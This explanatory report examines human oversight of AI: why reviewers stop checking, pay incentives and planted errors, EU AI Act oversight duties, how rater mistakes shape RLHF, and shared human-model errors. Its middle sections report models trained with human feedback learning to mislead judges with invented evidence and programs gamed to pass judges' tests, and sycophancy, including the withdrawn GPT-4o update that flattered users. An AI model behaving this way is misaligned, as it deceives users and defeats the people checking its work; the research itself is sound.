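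Many users had already stopped reviewing each command. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips approval requests. Nearly half of active command-line users had created a rule approving some commands in advance, often broad enough to allow almost any code to run.

### Paying someone to keep looking

Clicking through requests may look lazy, but someone who seldom finds an error has little reason to keep reading closely. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton business school, have turned this into an argument about pay, which Knowledge at Wharton summarises. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a more general version. In its simplest form, the argument goes like this:

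1. Careful checking costs the judge effort, and the employer can't see how carefully the judge checks.
2. The employer can see whether the final output is correct, at least for a sample, and pays for correct outputs.
3. Careful checking changes the result only if the AI was wrong and the judge notices. With an error rate of *e* and a catch rate of *c*, this happens in a share *c*·*e* of cases.
4. If checking costs the judge an amount *a* and each correct output earns a reward *R*, checking is worth the effort only if *R*·*c*·*e* > *a*, or *R* > *a*/(*c*·*e*).

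The rarer the AI's errors, the larger the reward has to be. Suppose careful checking costs the judge 50 cents' worth of effort and catches 40% of errors, while skimming catches none:

| AI's error rate | Reward needed for each correct output |
|---|---|
| 10% | $12.50 |
| 1% | $125 |
| 0.1% | $1,250 |

Part of this increase has nothing to do with incentives. Even a completely conscientious judge has to check 25 outputs for each error caught when the AI is wrong 10% of the time, and 250 when it is wrong 1% of the time, so the effort per caught error costs the same $12.50 and $125. But an employer who can't observe effort has to pay that amount for almost every output, including all those the AI got right without help.

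Yin and colleagues show that every payment rule based only on whether outputs are correct has this problem. Paying only when a whole batch is right, for instance, might slow the rise in cost, but the cost would still grow without limit as errors became rarer. Their model doesn't include fines or dismissal. A penalty for missed errors would have to grow in the same way to have the same effect, and a careful judge who catches 40% of errors would still incur it for the other 60%.

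According to Knowledge at Wharton, a rational firm may respond by delaying the AI, relying on it without human checks, or even choosing a less reliable AI that keeps people alert. Bastani and Cachon also favour systems with predictable weaknesses, because people can then save their effort for the cases where the AI is likely to fail.

There is some evidence that people adjust their effort in this way. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found that people put in less effort when they saw a confident AI prediction. The study's best arrangement automated the cases where the AI was confident and gave people the uncertain ones. Showing people the AI's predictions for the uncertain cases added almost no benefit.

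Yin and colleagues propose planting errors. If 5% of outputs contain a planted error, the judge in the example needs a bonus of $25 for each one they correct, because 0.05 × 0.4 × $25 is 50 cents. The bonuses then cost the employer an average of 50 cents per output, however rarely the AI itself makes errors. The method works only if judges can't tell planted errors from real ones. With an agent, the employer must also ensure that a planted action never takes effect if the judge approves it.

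### Checking without finding the defect

The argument about pay assumes that judges weigh the effort of checking against its likely benefit. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports something similar from interviews with 12 regular users of generative AI. They said they checked less when little was at stake, when they were short of time, or when the AI had been right before. One said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

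Not all of them chose this deliberately. Some realised only afterwards that they had not been paying attention. One realised it after finding that the AI had cited an article that did not exist. Others kept prompting and approving throughout a task but checked only whether the final result worked.

The researchers then had 36 people each complete six programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, one that passed the checks supplied with the task. The instructions said these checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases where they did not fix the defect, they rated their confidence that the code met all requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

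In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than run the supplied checks, but often they only reran the example provided or asked the agent to review its own work. In 40 cases they tested something specific to the task, and in 35 of those the test could have revealed the defect. They recognised the defect in 30 of these cases and fixed it in 26. They fixed two other defects without such a test.

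In one task, the code was supposed to add up a member's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Testing a cancelled charge was sensible but did not reveal the defect. A charge with an equal refund would have revealed it immediately, because the balance should have been zero, but a participant had to suspect a particular mistake to think of that test.

Experience helped with this. Beginners fixed 17% of silent defects and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

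Seeing the agent fail also made people more alert, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a task where the agent's code had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when they had completed a task with correct code in between. The second group had only six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues call this suggestive. If the effect is real, occasional visible failures won't keep a judge alert through a long run of correct actions.

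### Whether better design would help

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, blame much of this on how developers build agents. Users are expected to judge whether each action is safe while they try to get work done, often by answering a series of permission requests. The plans, reasoning traces and tool calls that would inform those judgements are long, scattered and quickly out of date, so users fall back on shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

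Mitchell and colleagues also argue that overseeing agents wears down the attention and skill it requires, so a capable overseer can become a poor one. They think developers should take the overseer's needs as seriously as the agent's abilities. One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for someone to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that someone has to authorise as they happen.

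They propose many changes, and the evidence for them is uneven. Several aim to make people think before they approve, for instance by recording their own view first. The heart-sound trial gave no sign that answering first protects people from a failing AI. Pausing to ask what assumption an approval rests on seems better suited to the failures that Dissanayake and colleagues observed, since many participants never asked what their tests had left out. However, that study did not test any remedy.

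Other proposals would reduce the number of decisions people have to make. The agent could finish a unit of work and present all of it for review at once, so that the reviewer would at least see related actions together. An organisation could also require approval only for actions that are hard to undo. If 20 of an agent's 1,000 actions are irreversible, a judge can read all 20, which raises *s* to 100% for the actions that matter most. Someone still has to identify those 20 correctly, and they might miss an action like giving the seller's lawyer access to a folder, which seems reversible but can't be undone once the lawyer has read the contents.

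Automated checks have the best measured results, if Anthropic's figures hold up, but they can also mislead. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, one participant assumed a solution was correct because it had passed the tests and the supplied checks. An automated check that removes the obvious errors could therefore make people less likely to catch the subtle ones that remain.

Mitchell and colleagues also suggest monitoring the judges. Organisations could plant errors, or watch for reviews that get shorter while approval rates stay the same. The time spent on a task may also be informative. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't, although fixing a defect itself takes time. Their gaze and heart rate were not reliable indicators. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring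 judges is a form of workplace surveillance, and that a measure tends to become less useful once people know they have to meet it.

Telling people what they missed may also help. Participants in the programming study saw the results of their first three tasks before starting the last three, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. But they also had more practice by then, and the study had no comparison group without feedback, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from feedback.

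Evidence from everyday work is scarce. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight university tutors who spent three months reviewing an AI assistant's conversations with statistics students. The tutors found the work repetitive and couldn't tell whether their corrections changed anything. Late in the term, the researchers added a filter for choosing which conversations to review, which made the work more stimulating, and a way to share cases with other tutors, which created a sense of community. The tutors still doubted that their work had any effect, which Faas and colleagues consider a flaw in the oversight arrangement that no interface can repair. The study was about the tutors' experience, so it doesn't show whether the changes helped them catch more of the assistant's errors.

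### What the law asks of an overseer

In some fields, the law will require human oversight whether or not these problems have been solved. Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants or grade exams. A lawyer's research agent would generally fall outside it. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to this must be able to:

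- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene or stop the system safely.

Article 26 adds that the organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

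These duties do not apply yet because Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, an amending law published in July 2026, postponed them. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including recruitment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices.

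Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. The experiment with warnings about AI errors suggested that people can be aware of automation bias without resisting it. Faas and colleagues add that a person who must approve every output, and does so as a matter of routine, provides no oversight.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green of the University of Michigan School of Information surveyed 41 such policies and argued more broadly that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. Requiring human oversight can then make matters worse, because it gives a government grounds to adopt a flawed system and shifts the blame for the system's mistakes onto the person assigned to watch it.

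A defender of Article 14 could point to the word "effectively" and argue that a person who approves everything isn't overseeing the system effectively. That reading would answer part of Green's objection, but only if regulators asked for proof. Green would require an agency to show that the planned oversight works before it adopts an algorithm. For an AI agent, that would mean planting errors and measuring how many the overseers catch in sessions as long as the ones they will work.

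## What happens when human mistakes become a training signal

Developers use raters' verdicts to change a model during training. If a rater prefers a wrong answer about the flat, the mistake can affect everyone who later asks a similar question, whereas a reviewer who approves the same answer for a client harms only that client.

In RLHF, the verdict reaches the language model through the reward model. Developers often fit the reward model with the Bradley-Terry formula, which gives each answer a score *r* such that

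P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*_A − *r*_B)))

The difference between A's score and B's is therefore log(P / (1 − P)), where P is the share of raters who prefer A. If three quarters of raters prefer A, then A scores log 3, or about 1.1, more than B. The formula has no term for whether A is true, so truth affects the scores only through raters' preferences.

### Random and systematic mistakes

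Some mistakes are unrelated to the content of the answers. A tired rater may click the wrong button, or misread one answer when they could as easily have misread the other. Suppose 90% of careful raters would prefer the better of two answers, but a random fifth of all clicks are reversed. The share preferring the better answer drops to 74%, and its lead in score drops from 2.2 to about 1.0. Because the better answer still leads, the reward model will rank the two correctly with enough judgments.

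Other mistakes favour a particular kind of answer. Raters might tend to prefer an answer that cites six old cases to a shorter one that mentions the 2018 amendment, and the reward model can then apply the same preference to answers about medicine or tax. Collecting more verdicts makes the problem worse if each rater is more likely to be wrong than right. The majority of 101 independent raters is right about 98% of the time if each has a 60% chance of choosing the right answer, but only about 2% of the time if each has a 40% chance.

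### Training on the answers raters accept

The simplest way to train on verdicts is to keep the outputs that raters accept and train the model to imitate them. Suppose a model's outputs are 60% correct, 10% wrong but plausible, and 30% plainly wrong:

| | Outputs | Raters accept | Outputs kept | Share of kept outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 60 | 90% | 54 | 90.8% |
| Wrong but plausible | 10 | 40% | 4 | 6.7% |
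| Plainly wrong | 30 | 5% | 1.5 | 2.5% |
| Total | 100 | | 59.5 | 100% |

If the retrained model's outputs have the same mix as the ones the developers kept, its accuracy rises from 60% to about 91%. Even plausible errors become rarer, falling from 10 to 6.7 in every 100 outputs, but their share of all errors rises from 25% to about 73%.

This makes the same raters less effective. They rejected 6 of the original model's 10 plausible errors and 28.5 of its 30 plain ones, or about 86% overall. They still reject 60% of the retrained model's plausible errors and 95% of its plain ones, but their overall catch rate falls to about 70% because a larger share of the errors are now plausible.

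The lower catch rate matters most if these people go on to review the model's work in use. They reject 10% of correct outputs. Their catch rate used to be 8.6 times that false alarm rate, well above the 1.5 times needed to break even. With the retrained model, it is about 7 times the false alarm rate, and breaking even takes nearly 10. Review used to remove many errors, but if the reviewers spoil every correct answer they reject, it now adds more errors than it removes.

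Raters' mistakes matter less when they select outputs for training than when they review them, because a correct output that a rater rejects is only left out of the training data. A second round of selection with the same raters would still raise accuracy, to about 97%.

### When the wrong answer is more convincing

Selection improves accuracy only if raters accept correct outputs more often than wrong ones. Suppose that on questions about specific performance, 60% of a model's answers correctly apply the 2018 amendment and 40% give the old rule. Raters who learned the old rule accept half of the correct answers and 80% of the wrong ones. Of every 100 answers, they keep 30 correct ones and 32 wrong ones, so accuracy falls to 48%. A second round lowers it to 37%, and after five rounds it is about 13%.

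Each round multiplies the odds of a correct answer by the acceptance rate for correct answers divided by the acceptance rate for wrong ones, which here is 0.5 / 0.8, or 0.625. If questions about specific performance are a small part of the training data, the model's overall accuracy can go up while its answers to them get worse.

Training against a reward model can have a stronger effect than a round of selection. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses the usual version, in which developers maximise the reward but penalise the model for moving too far from where it started. In the ideal solution, each answer's probability is its original probability multiplied by e^(β*r*) and rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1, where *r* is the answer's reward and β measures how hard the developers push for reward.

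If there are only two possible answers, and a share P of raters prefer the wrong one, this multiplies the odds of the wrong answer by (P / (1 − P))^β. Suppose P is 56%, a slight preference, and the model starts by giving each answer half the time:

| Strength of training, β | How often the model gives the wrong answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 56% |
| 5 | 77% |
| 10 | 92% |

How common the wrong answer becomes also depends on how common it was to begin with. If the model initially gave it 0.1% of the time, even β = 10 would raise that to only about 1%.

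Shapira and colleagues assume a reward model trained on unlimited data, so collecting more verdicts from the same raters would not remove the effect. Real training only approximates this condition. With more than two possible answers, the strength of raters' preferences matters as well as their direction. Suppose raters compare ten pairs of answers, where one answer in each pair agrees with a user's false belief and the other corrects it. In nine pairs, 55% of raters prefer the agreeing answer, but in the tenth only 1% do. If P is the share who prefer the agreeing answer, the average of log(P / (1 − P)) across the ten pairs is negative. The reward model therefore scores correction higher on average, even though most raters preferred the agreeing answer in nine of the ten pairs.

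### An early experiment on misleading answers

In the selection example, raters catch fewer errors because the errors that are easy to spot disappear. Training might also make a model's wrong answers more convincing. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this on two tasks in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*.

In the first task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it with two reward models, one that imitated people's verdicts on this kind of argument and one that imitated general preferences from a website where users compare chatbots. In the second task, a model wrote short programs. The researchers had too few human verdicts on these to train a reward model. They had found that people judged programs by writing a few simple tests, so they rewarded programs that passed the two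 easiest tests for each problem.

They then hired 35 people to judge the answers, with three minutes for each, and 10 students with programming experience to judge the programs, with ten minutes for each. To compare like with like, they calculated how often people approved wrong outputs only for questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. In terms of catch rates, the results were:

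| | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Answers, reward model for this task | 59.0% | 34.9% |
| Answers, general reward model | 53.3% | 29.8% |
| Programs | 70.4% | 52.1% |

After training, people approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the models' outputs, although the models had barely become more accurate. With the task-specific reward model, people's verdicts were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. Carelessness doesn't seem to explain this, because people used the full three minutes for answers both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on programs after training.

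The trained models' wrong answers contained more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence. One trained model's program passed every test its judge wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but failed the judge's first test. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, accuracy improved and the wrong outputs misled people far less often.

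In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examine the code and dispute that this was ordinary RLHF. During training on the question-answering task, the reward models scored answers without seeing the passage. The language model saw only the beginning of the passage, which in roughly 87% of cases did not contain enough information to answer the question, according to GPT-4o. A model trained this way can hardly earn more reward by answering correctly, which leaves sounding correct as the way to earn it. The program-writing model had to keep its outputs short, which may have encouraged dense code that people found hard to read.

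Chandna and colleagues reran the question task with the general reward model, a newer language model and the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%. The original team replied that it had limited the information deliberately, because real raters can't check long documents in the time they have. Chandna and colleagues answered that the original paper never mentioned this choice. They accept that training on human feedback can reward models for misleading people, but think the original experiment greatly exaggerates the effect.

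The critics did not repeat the part with human judges, though, and higher accuracy doesn't show whether the remaining errors became harder to catch. In the selection example, accuracy rose by 31 points while the catch rate fell by about 17. The original experiment is best read as evidence about rewards that don't depend on the facts, such as those from a rater who never opens the statute rather than one who checks it.

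### Sycophancy

Raters can also favour answers that agree with the person asking. A model trained on such verdicts may become sycophantic, telling users what they want to hear even when the users are wrong. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found sycophancy in all five assistants they tested. When a user suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

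To find out whether raters were responsible, the researchers analysed 15,000 of people's comparisons of paired answers. GPT-4 labelled how the answers differed on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more assertive, and a statistical model predicted the raters' choices from these labels. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. Raters also preferred truthful answers, and no single feature changed the probability of a preference by more than about six percentage points. A change of that size turns an even chance into roughly the 56% in the example above. The effect is small in any one comparison but can grow under strong training.

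Training against a reward model didn't always have this effect. When Sharma and colleagues selected answers with the reward model behind Claude 2, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased. Results from Shapira and colleagues can partly explain why. For each of many questions, they had public reward models score 64 answers that agreed with a user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. On 30 to 40% of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers made the model more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the rest.

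#### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this to several changes that had each looked beneficial. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI published no experiment separating the effects of the changes.

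The checks before release also relied largely on people's approval. The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, but these did not measure sycophancy, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision. Users' reactions had already helped to train the update, so they were a poor check on it, and the expert testers were a better external guide.

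The people who rated the answers had also asked the questions. Shapira and colleagues suspect that this makes sycophancy worse, because someone who holds a false belief may prefer an answer that repeats it. If so, having a different person judge each answer would help unless that person held the same false belief, but the researchers have not tested this.

#### Where sycophancy enters

Two studies from late 2026 cast doubt on how much of the problem comes from raters' preferences. Both use open models whose developers published versions from different stages of training. Between pre-training and preference training, developers usually add supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers.

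*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) gave three models three tests of sycophancy at each stage of training. After fine-tuning, every model's score on every test was already at least 92% of its score after preference training. Preference training increased sycophancy in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* that the word "sycophancy" covers two behaviours with different origins. In one, the question contains a claim such as "I think the answer is B". In the other, the user objects after the model has answered.

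For the first behaviour, they measured how firmly a model held its answer by its lead, which is the log-probability of that answer minus that of the suggested one. They called the reduction in this lead the push. A model switches to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the lead. For example, if a model gives its answer a probability of 80% and the suggested one 10%, the lead is log 8, or about 2.1, and a push of 1 doesn't change the answer. If the probabilities are 50% and 40%, the lead is about 0.2, and the same push does change it.

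Models that had only been pre-trained already responded to claims included in the question, and they responded more strongly to a professor's claim than to one from someone known to be unreliable. Later training made the margin by which models favored their answers over the alternatives about two to twenty times as large. They therefore switched answers less often, but a claim didn't necessarily shift their preferences any less. A test that counts only switches could make these models look more resistant to sycophancy than they are. The larger margin also makes a model less likely to abandon a wrong answer when a user correctly objects.

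The second behaviour mostly appeared after pre-training. When a user objected without giving a reason, the pre-trained models usually kept correct answers. The released models gave up more than half of the answers they had held loosely, and between 6% and 52% of those they had held most firmly. In the Tülu 3 family, the fine-tuned version gave in most, and preference training reduced the problem. In the OLMo 2 family, the problem grew at every stage.

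The two studies' seemingly conflicting figures for pre-trained models don't measure the same thing. On Yang and colleagues' factual test, these models abandoned correct answers in 59 to 78% of cases, but the test used increasingly forceful objections, some with reasons and citations. Yao and colleagues used an objection that contained neither, and the test formats also differed.

These results make it unlikely that raters' preferences are the only source of sycophancy, or even the main one in these models, but those preferences could still have a large effect in other models. The main experiments covered models with at most 8 billion parameters, and in the families where researchers could isolate the preference stage, developers trained directly on comparisons without a reward model. Neither study tested anything like the thumbs-up reward in GPT-4o. The examples used in fine-tuning can also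 carry raters' preferences. OpenAI says it uses answers written by people or by existing models, and some of those models may have learned to please raters.

### What better ratings would remove

*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that developers can't fix sycophancy with more data. It reasons that a rater who only says which of two answers is better can't convey whether it was really better or just more agreeable, so more comparisons of the same kind will repeat the confusion. This is a good argument against relying on more data, but it is weaker against developers who change who judges the answers, what they ask those judges for, or where the reward comes from.

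Using expert raters removes mistakes that come from ignorance. A property lawyer who keeps up with legislation would reject the old rule on specific performance, which a general rater might accept. But she can still share her profession's mistakes, prefer an answer that flatters her, or run out of time. The programmers in Wen and colleagues' study knew Python well, yet training the model still made them worse at judging its programs.

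Written rubrics prevent some mistakes about what to look for. If a rubric asks whether the answer applies the law in force on the date of the contract, a rater can't pass the answer just because it is long and sounds confident, but the rater still has to find out what the law was. Rubrics also make raters more consistent, which reduces random error, but a mistake in the rubric biases every verdict in the same direction. Oliveira and colleagues found that giving correctness its own box doesn't guarantee that raters judge it separately.

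Rewards based on tests, such as running a program to see whether it works, remove the rater's opinion from whatever the test covers. They do not address behavior outside the test, including whether a model gives in to a user who is wrong. Two of the models that Yang and colleagues studied went through a later stage of training with such rewards. Sycophancy was slightly or considerably higher afterwards in five of six comparisons, and slightly lower in the other.

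Developers can also correct the reward itself. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty when an answer agrees with a user's false belief, and they derive the smallest penalty that would stop training from increasing sycophancy. To apply it, a developer needs to know which beliefs are false and have a reliable way to detect agreement. If that method misses subtle agreement, training can favour answers that agree subtly. When OpenAI withdrew its update, experts told Fortune (2025) that there was no easy fix and that targeted changes might bring only small improvements.

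AISI's research agenda treats the rest as an open problem in designing how people give feedback. It assumes that someone could in principle establish the quality of each output. One proposal is to combine several raters' verdicts, which reduces random error but helps against a systematic mistake only if most of the raters don't make it. Letting raters discuss the output first could help if one of them knows about the amendment and persuades the others, but a confident colleague could just as easily persuade them of the old rule.

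Another proposal is to give more weight to confident verdicts, which works only if raters tend to be less sure when they are wrong. If 40 raters choose the right answer with 60% confidence and 60 choose the wrong one with 90% confidence, weighting by confidence raises the wrong answer's share of the vote from 60% to 69%. This is a danger after RLHF, because Wen and colleagues found that people became fully confident in more of the wrong arguments.

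AISI also asks whether raters should spend longer on each verdict, given that they would then produce fewer. The answer depends on whether haste pushes raters towards the same wrong answer or only makes them less consistent. Suppose a budget pays for 1,000 quick verdicts or 200 slow ones, and raters choose the wrong answer 60% of the time when they hurry and 30% of the time when they look up the statute. Most of the quick verdicts will almost certainly favour the wrong answer, and most of the slow ones the right answer. If haste caused only random slips, and quick raters were still right 60% of the time, the 1,000 quick verdicts would be enough to rank the two answers correctly. To find out which kind of mistake hurried raters make, a developer would need to test them on questions with known answers.

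## Errors people and models share because they learned from the same texts

A rater who takes her time can still choose the wrong answer if everything she has read on the subject is wrong. Language models and their raters have learned from much of the same writing, so a falsehood common in that writing can look right to both. The specialist in property law made this kind of mistake when she and the model both relied on the 2022 ruling.

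Ludwig Wittgenstein describes a similar failure in section 265 of *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). He imagines someone who tries to check one memory against another that he can't test, and compares him to a person who buys several copies of the morning paper to make sure its report is true. A second copy would reveal a smudge or a missing page in the first, but not a false report, because every copy contains the same one.

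A judge has usually read some texts that the model wasn't trained on, though, and she disbelieves some of the texts they have in common. Her check is more useful the less her errors overlap with the model's.

### What overlapping errors do to the catch rate

Suppose a judge answers each yes-or-no question herself and rejects the model's answer when it differs from hers. The model is wrong on a share *p* of the questions and the judge on a share *q*. The share on which both are wrong is

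P(both wrong) = *p*·*q* + *ρ*·√(*p*(1 − *p*)·*q*(1 − *q*))

where *ρ* is the correlation between the model's errors and the judge's. If their errors are independent, *ρ* is 0 and they are both wrong only as often as chance would produce, which is *p*·*q*. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so when both are wrong they agree, and the judge accepts the error. Her catch rate is therefore 1 − P(both wrong)/*p*.

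If the model is wrong 10% of the time and the judge 20%, the results are:

| Correlation *ρ* | Both wrong | Catch rate | Judge and model agree | Share of agreed answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 80% | 74% | 2.7% |
| 0.25 | 5% | 50% | 80% | 6.3% |
| 0.5 | 8% | 20% | 86% | 9.3% |
| 0.67 | 10% | 0% | 90% | 11.1% |

The judge is right on 80% of the questions in every row, so a test of her knowledge alone would not show how strongly her errors correlate with the model's. A high correlation might reassure her employer, because she and the model disagree less often. But at a correlation of 0.5, her agreement only lowers the chance that an answer is wrong from 10% to 9.3%. In the last row, she makes every mistake the model makes and some of her own, so her agreement slightly raises that chance.

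If she replaced the model's answer with her own whenever they differed, 20% of the final answers in every row would be wrong. She would do better to look up the answer whenever they disagreed. If she always found the correct answer, only the errors in the second column would remain.

The formula for both being wrong also holds for questions with more than two answers, so it applies to the people and the model that Xu and colleagues compared. GPT-5-mini and the majority of people were both wrong on about 22% of questions. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on about 16%, so the correlation between their errors is roughly 0.29. The majority was right on 29% of the questions the model got wrong, compared with the 50% expected if the errors were independent.

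### Three reasons why errors overlap

Learning from the same texts is only one possible reason for a correlation like this. People and models may also reason in similarly biased ways. Someone who has never seen the bat-and-ball puzzle can still give the wrong answer of 10 cents.

Errors can also overlap just because some questions are hard for anyone. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard. The model gets 2% of the easy ones and 18% of the hard ones wrong, and the judge gets 5% and 35% wrong. Their overall error rates are still 10% and 20%, and their errors are independent within each half. But both are wrong on 3.2% of all questions, so the judge catches only 68% of the model's errors, down from 80%.

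Different evidence would point to each cause:

| Cause | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| Common texts | The error becomes rarer in models trained without the misleading texts, and in people who haven't read them. |
| Common biases of reasoning | The error occurs in problems about invented things that no text discusses, and depends on how someone presents the problem. |
| Difficulty | The overlap disappears among equally hard questions, and wrong answers are spread over the available options. |

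These tests aren't decisive. A model may have learned a biased way of reasoning from texts in which people reason that way, and a hard question may have one wrong answer that nearly everyone finds tempting. Looking for the cause is still worthwhile because different causes have different remedies. People can correct a falsehood from common texts by consulting other sources, but they need only a quick sum to correct a wrong answer to the bat-and-ball puzzle.

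### Falsehoods that models imitate

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, coined the term "imitative falsehood" for a false answer that is likely given a model's training text. For example, GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, answered that cracking your knuckles may lead to arthritis, probably because it had learned this from what people often write. By contrast, when it multiplied 1,241 by 123 and got 14,812 instead of 152,643, it had failed to learn how to multiply such numbers.

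TruthfulQA contains 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly because of a misconception. The best version of GPT-3 gave true answers to 58% of them, and one person who could search the web gave true answers to 94% of a sample. Replies such as "no comment" counted as true. When answers also had to be informative, GPT-3 scored 21% and the person 87%. About half of the questions were those left after the researchers removed the ones GPT-3 consistently got right, so its scores are a poor measure of how truthful it was in general.

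Larger models were usually less truthful than smaller ones from the same family, as one would expect if they were better at imitating their training text, including its falsehoods. When asked about smashing a mirror, a small version of GPT-3 explained that a mirror is a piece of glass, while the largest version predicted seven years of bad luck.

Lin and colleagues also tested whether the wording of the questions caused the errors. When they changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, larger models did better than smaller ones. Paraphrasing the original questions hardly changed the scores. Both results fit the idea that models had learned the misconceptions themselves, but the researchers did not vary the training text, which would have been the most direct test.

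TruthfulQA compares models with one person, who could consult the web and was advised to spend two minutes on each question, so it doesn't measure how often an unaided person would accept the same falsehoods. The comparison is still informative because GPT-3 learned largely from web pages, and someone who can decide which pages to trust may reach the truth from much the same material that misled the model.

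Human feedback later reduced the problem. According to OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023), the pre-trained model did only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA, but it improved greatly after RLHF. Raters can evidently help correct misconceptions they don't share. TruthfulQA scores are harder to interpret for today's models, because the questions and answers have been public since 2021 and may be in their training text.

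Even a perfect score would not rule out the most worrying errors. Lin and colleagues could include a misconception only if they knew it was false and had a source to support the true answer. A falsehood that they and everyone they consulted believed would either be missing from the test or appear as a correct answer. Specialists can at least recognise that the outdated rule on specific performance is false.

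### Similar reasoning in people and models

Researchers can test whether models share people's reasoning biases by using problems that no text discusses. In *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning*, Richardson, Kearns and colleagues (2025) gave 38 models 383 logic problems about invented subjects, such as the magical properties of cosmic dust. They generated the problems with a program based on a theory of human reasoning, so that the theory predicted a particular fallacy for each one.

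The theory explains mistakes such as this one. In an earlier experiment, people were told that either Mary has an ace and another player has a king, or John has a queen and another player has a jack. They were also told that Sally has a king. When asked whether it follows that Mary has an ace, 60% said yes. It doesn't follow, because Sally could have a king while John has a queen and someone else has a jack. According to the theory, people keep several possibilities in mind and drop the ones that don't seem to match new information. Here they too quickly drop the possibility that John has a queen.

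Models answered 41% of the problems correctly on average, and stronger models did no better than weaker ones. But when stronger models were wrong, a larger share of their mistakes were the predicted fallacies, though with many exceptions (the rank correlation was 0.36). Reversing the order of the premises turned half of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's fallacies and 68% of GPT-4.5's into correct answers. The order of the premises also affects people's conclusions.

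No people answered these 383 problems, so the study compares models with a theory of how people reason. It also doesn't rule out that the shared errors come from common texts. Richardson and colleagues point out that stronger models may have trained on more human reasoning that contains fallacies, or that RLHF may have made their reasoning more alike.

Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave 142 people and 46 models short everyday scenarios with two possible completions. In one, the soup is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the soup gets either warmer or colder. The correct answer is colder, because the soup isn't on the stove, but people and models often got this wrong. Both did well when the soup was on the stove.

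People answered 71% of the questions correctly. The model that resembled them most, gemma-4-12b, answered 61% correctly and tended to do badly on the same categories of question, with a correlation of 0.89 across categories. The similarity was only moderate for individual questions. A second group of people often repeated their mistakes when they saw the same question again, and even gave reasons for them, so carelessness was not the only cause.

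The researchers also checked whether models matched people only because some phrases are more common in text than others. The match hardly weakened when they accounted for how often three-word sequences occur and how predictable the wording was to an older model. This is evidence against the simplest explanation based on shared texts, but a model could still have learned from text how people usually think about stoves and soup.

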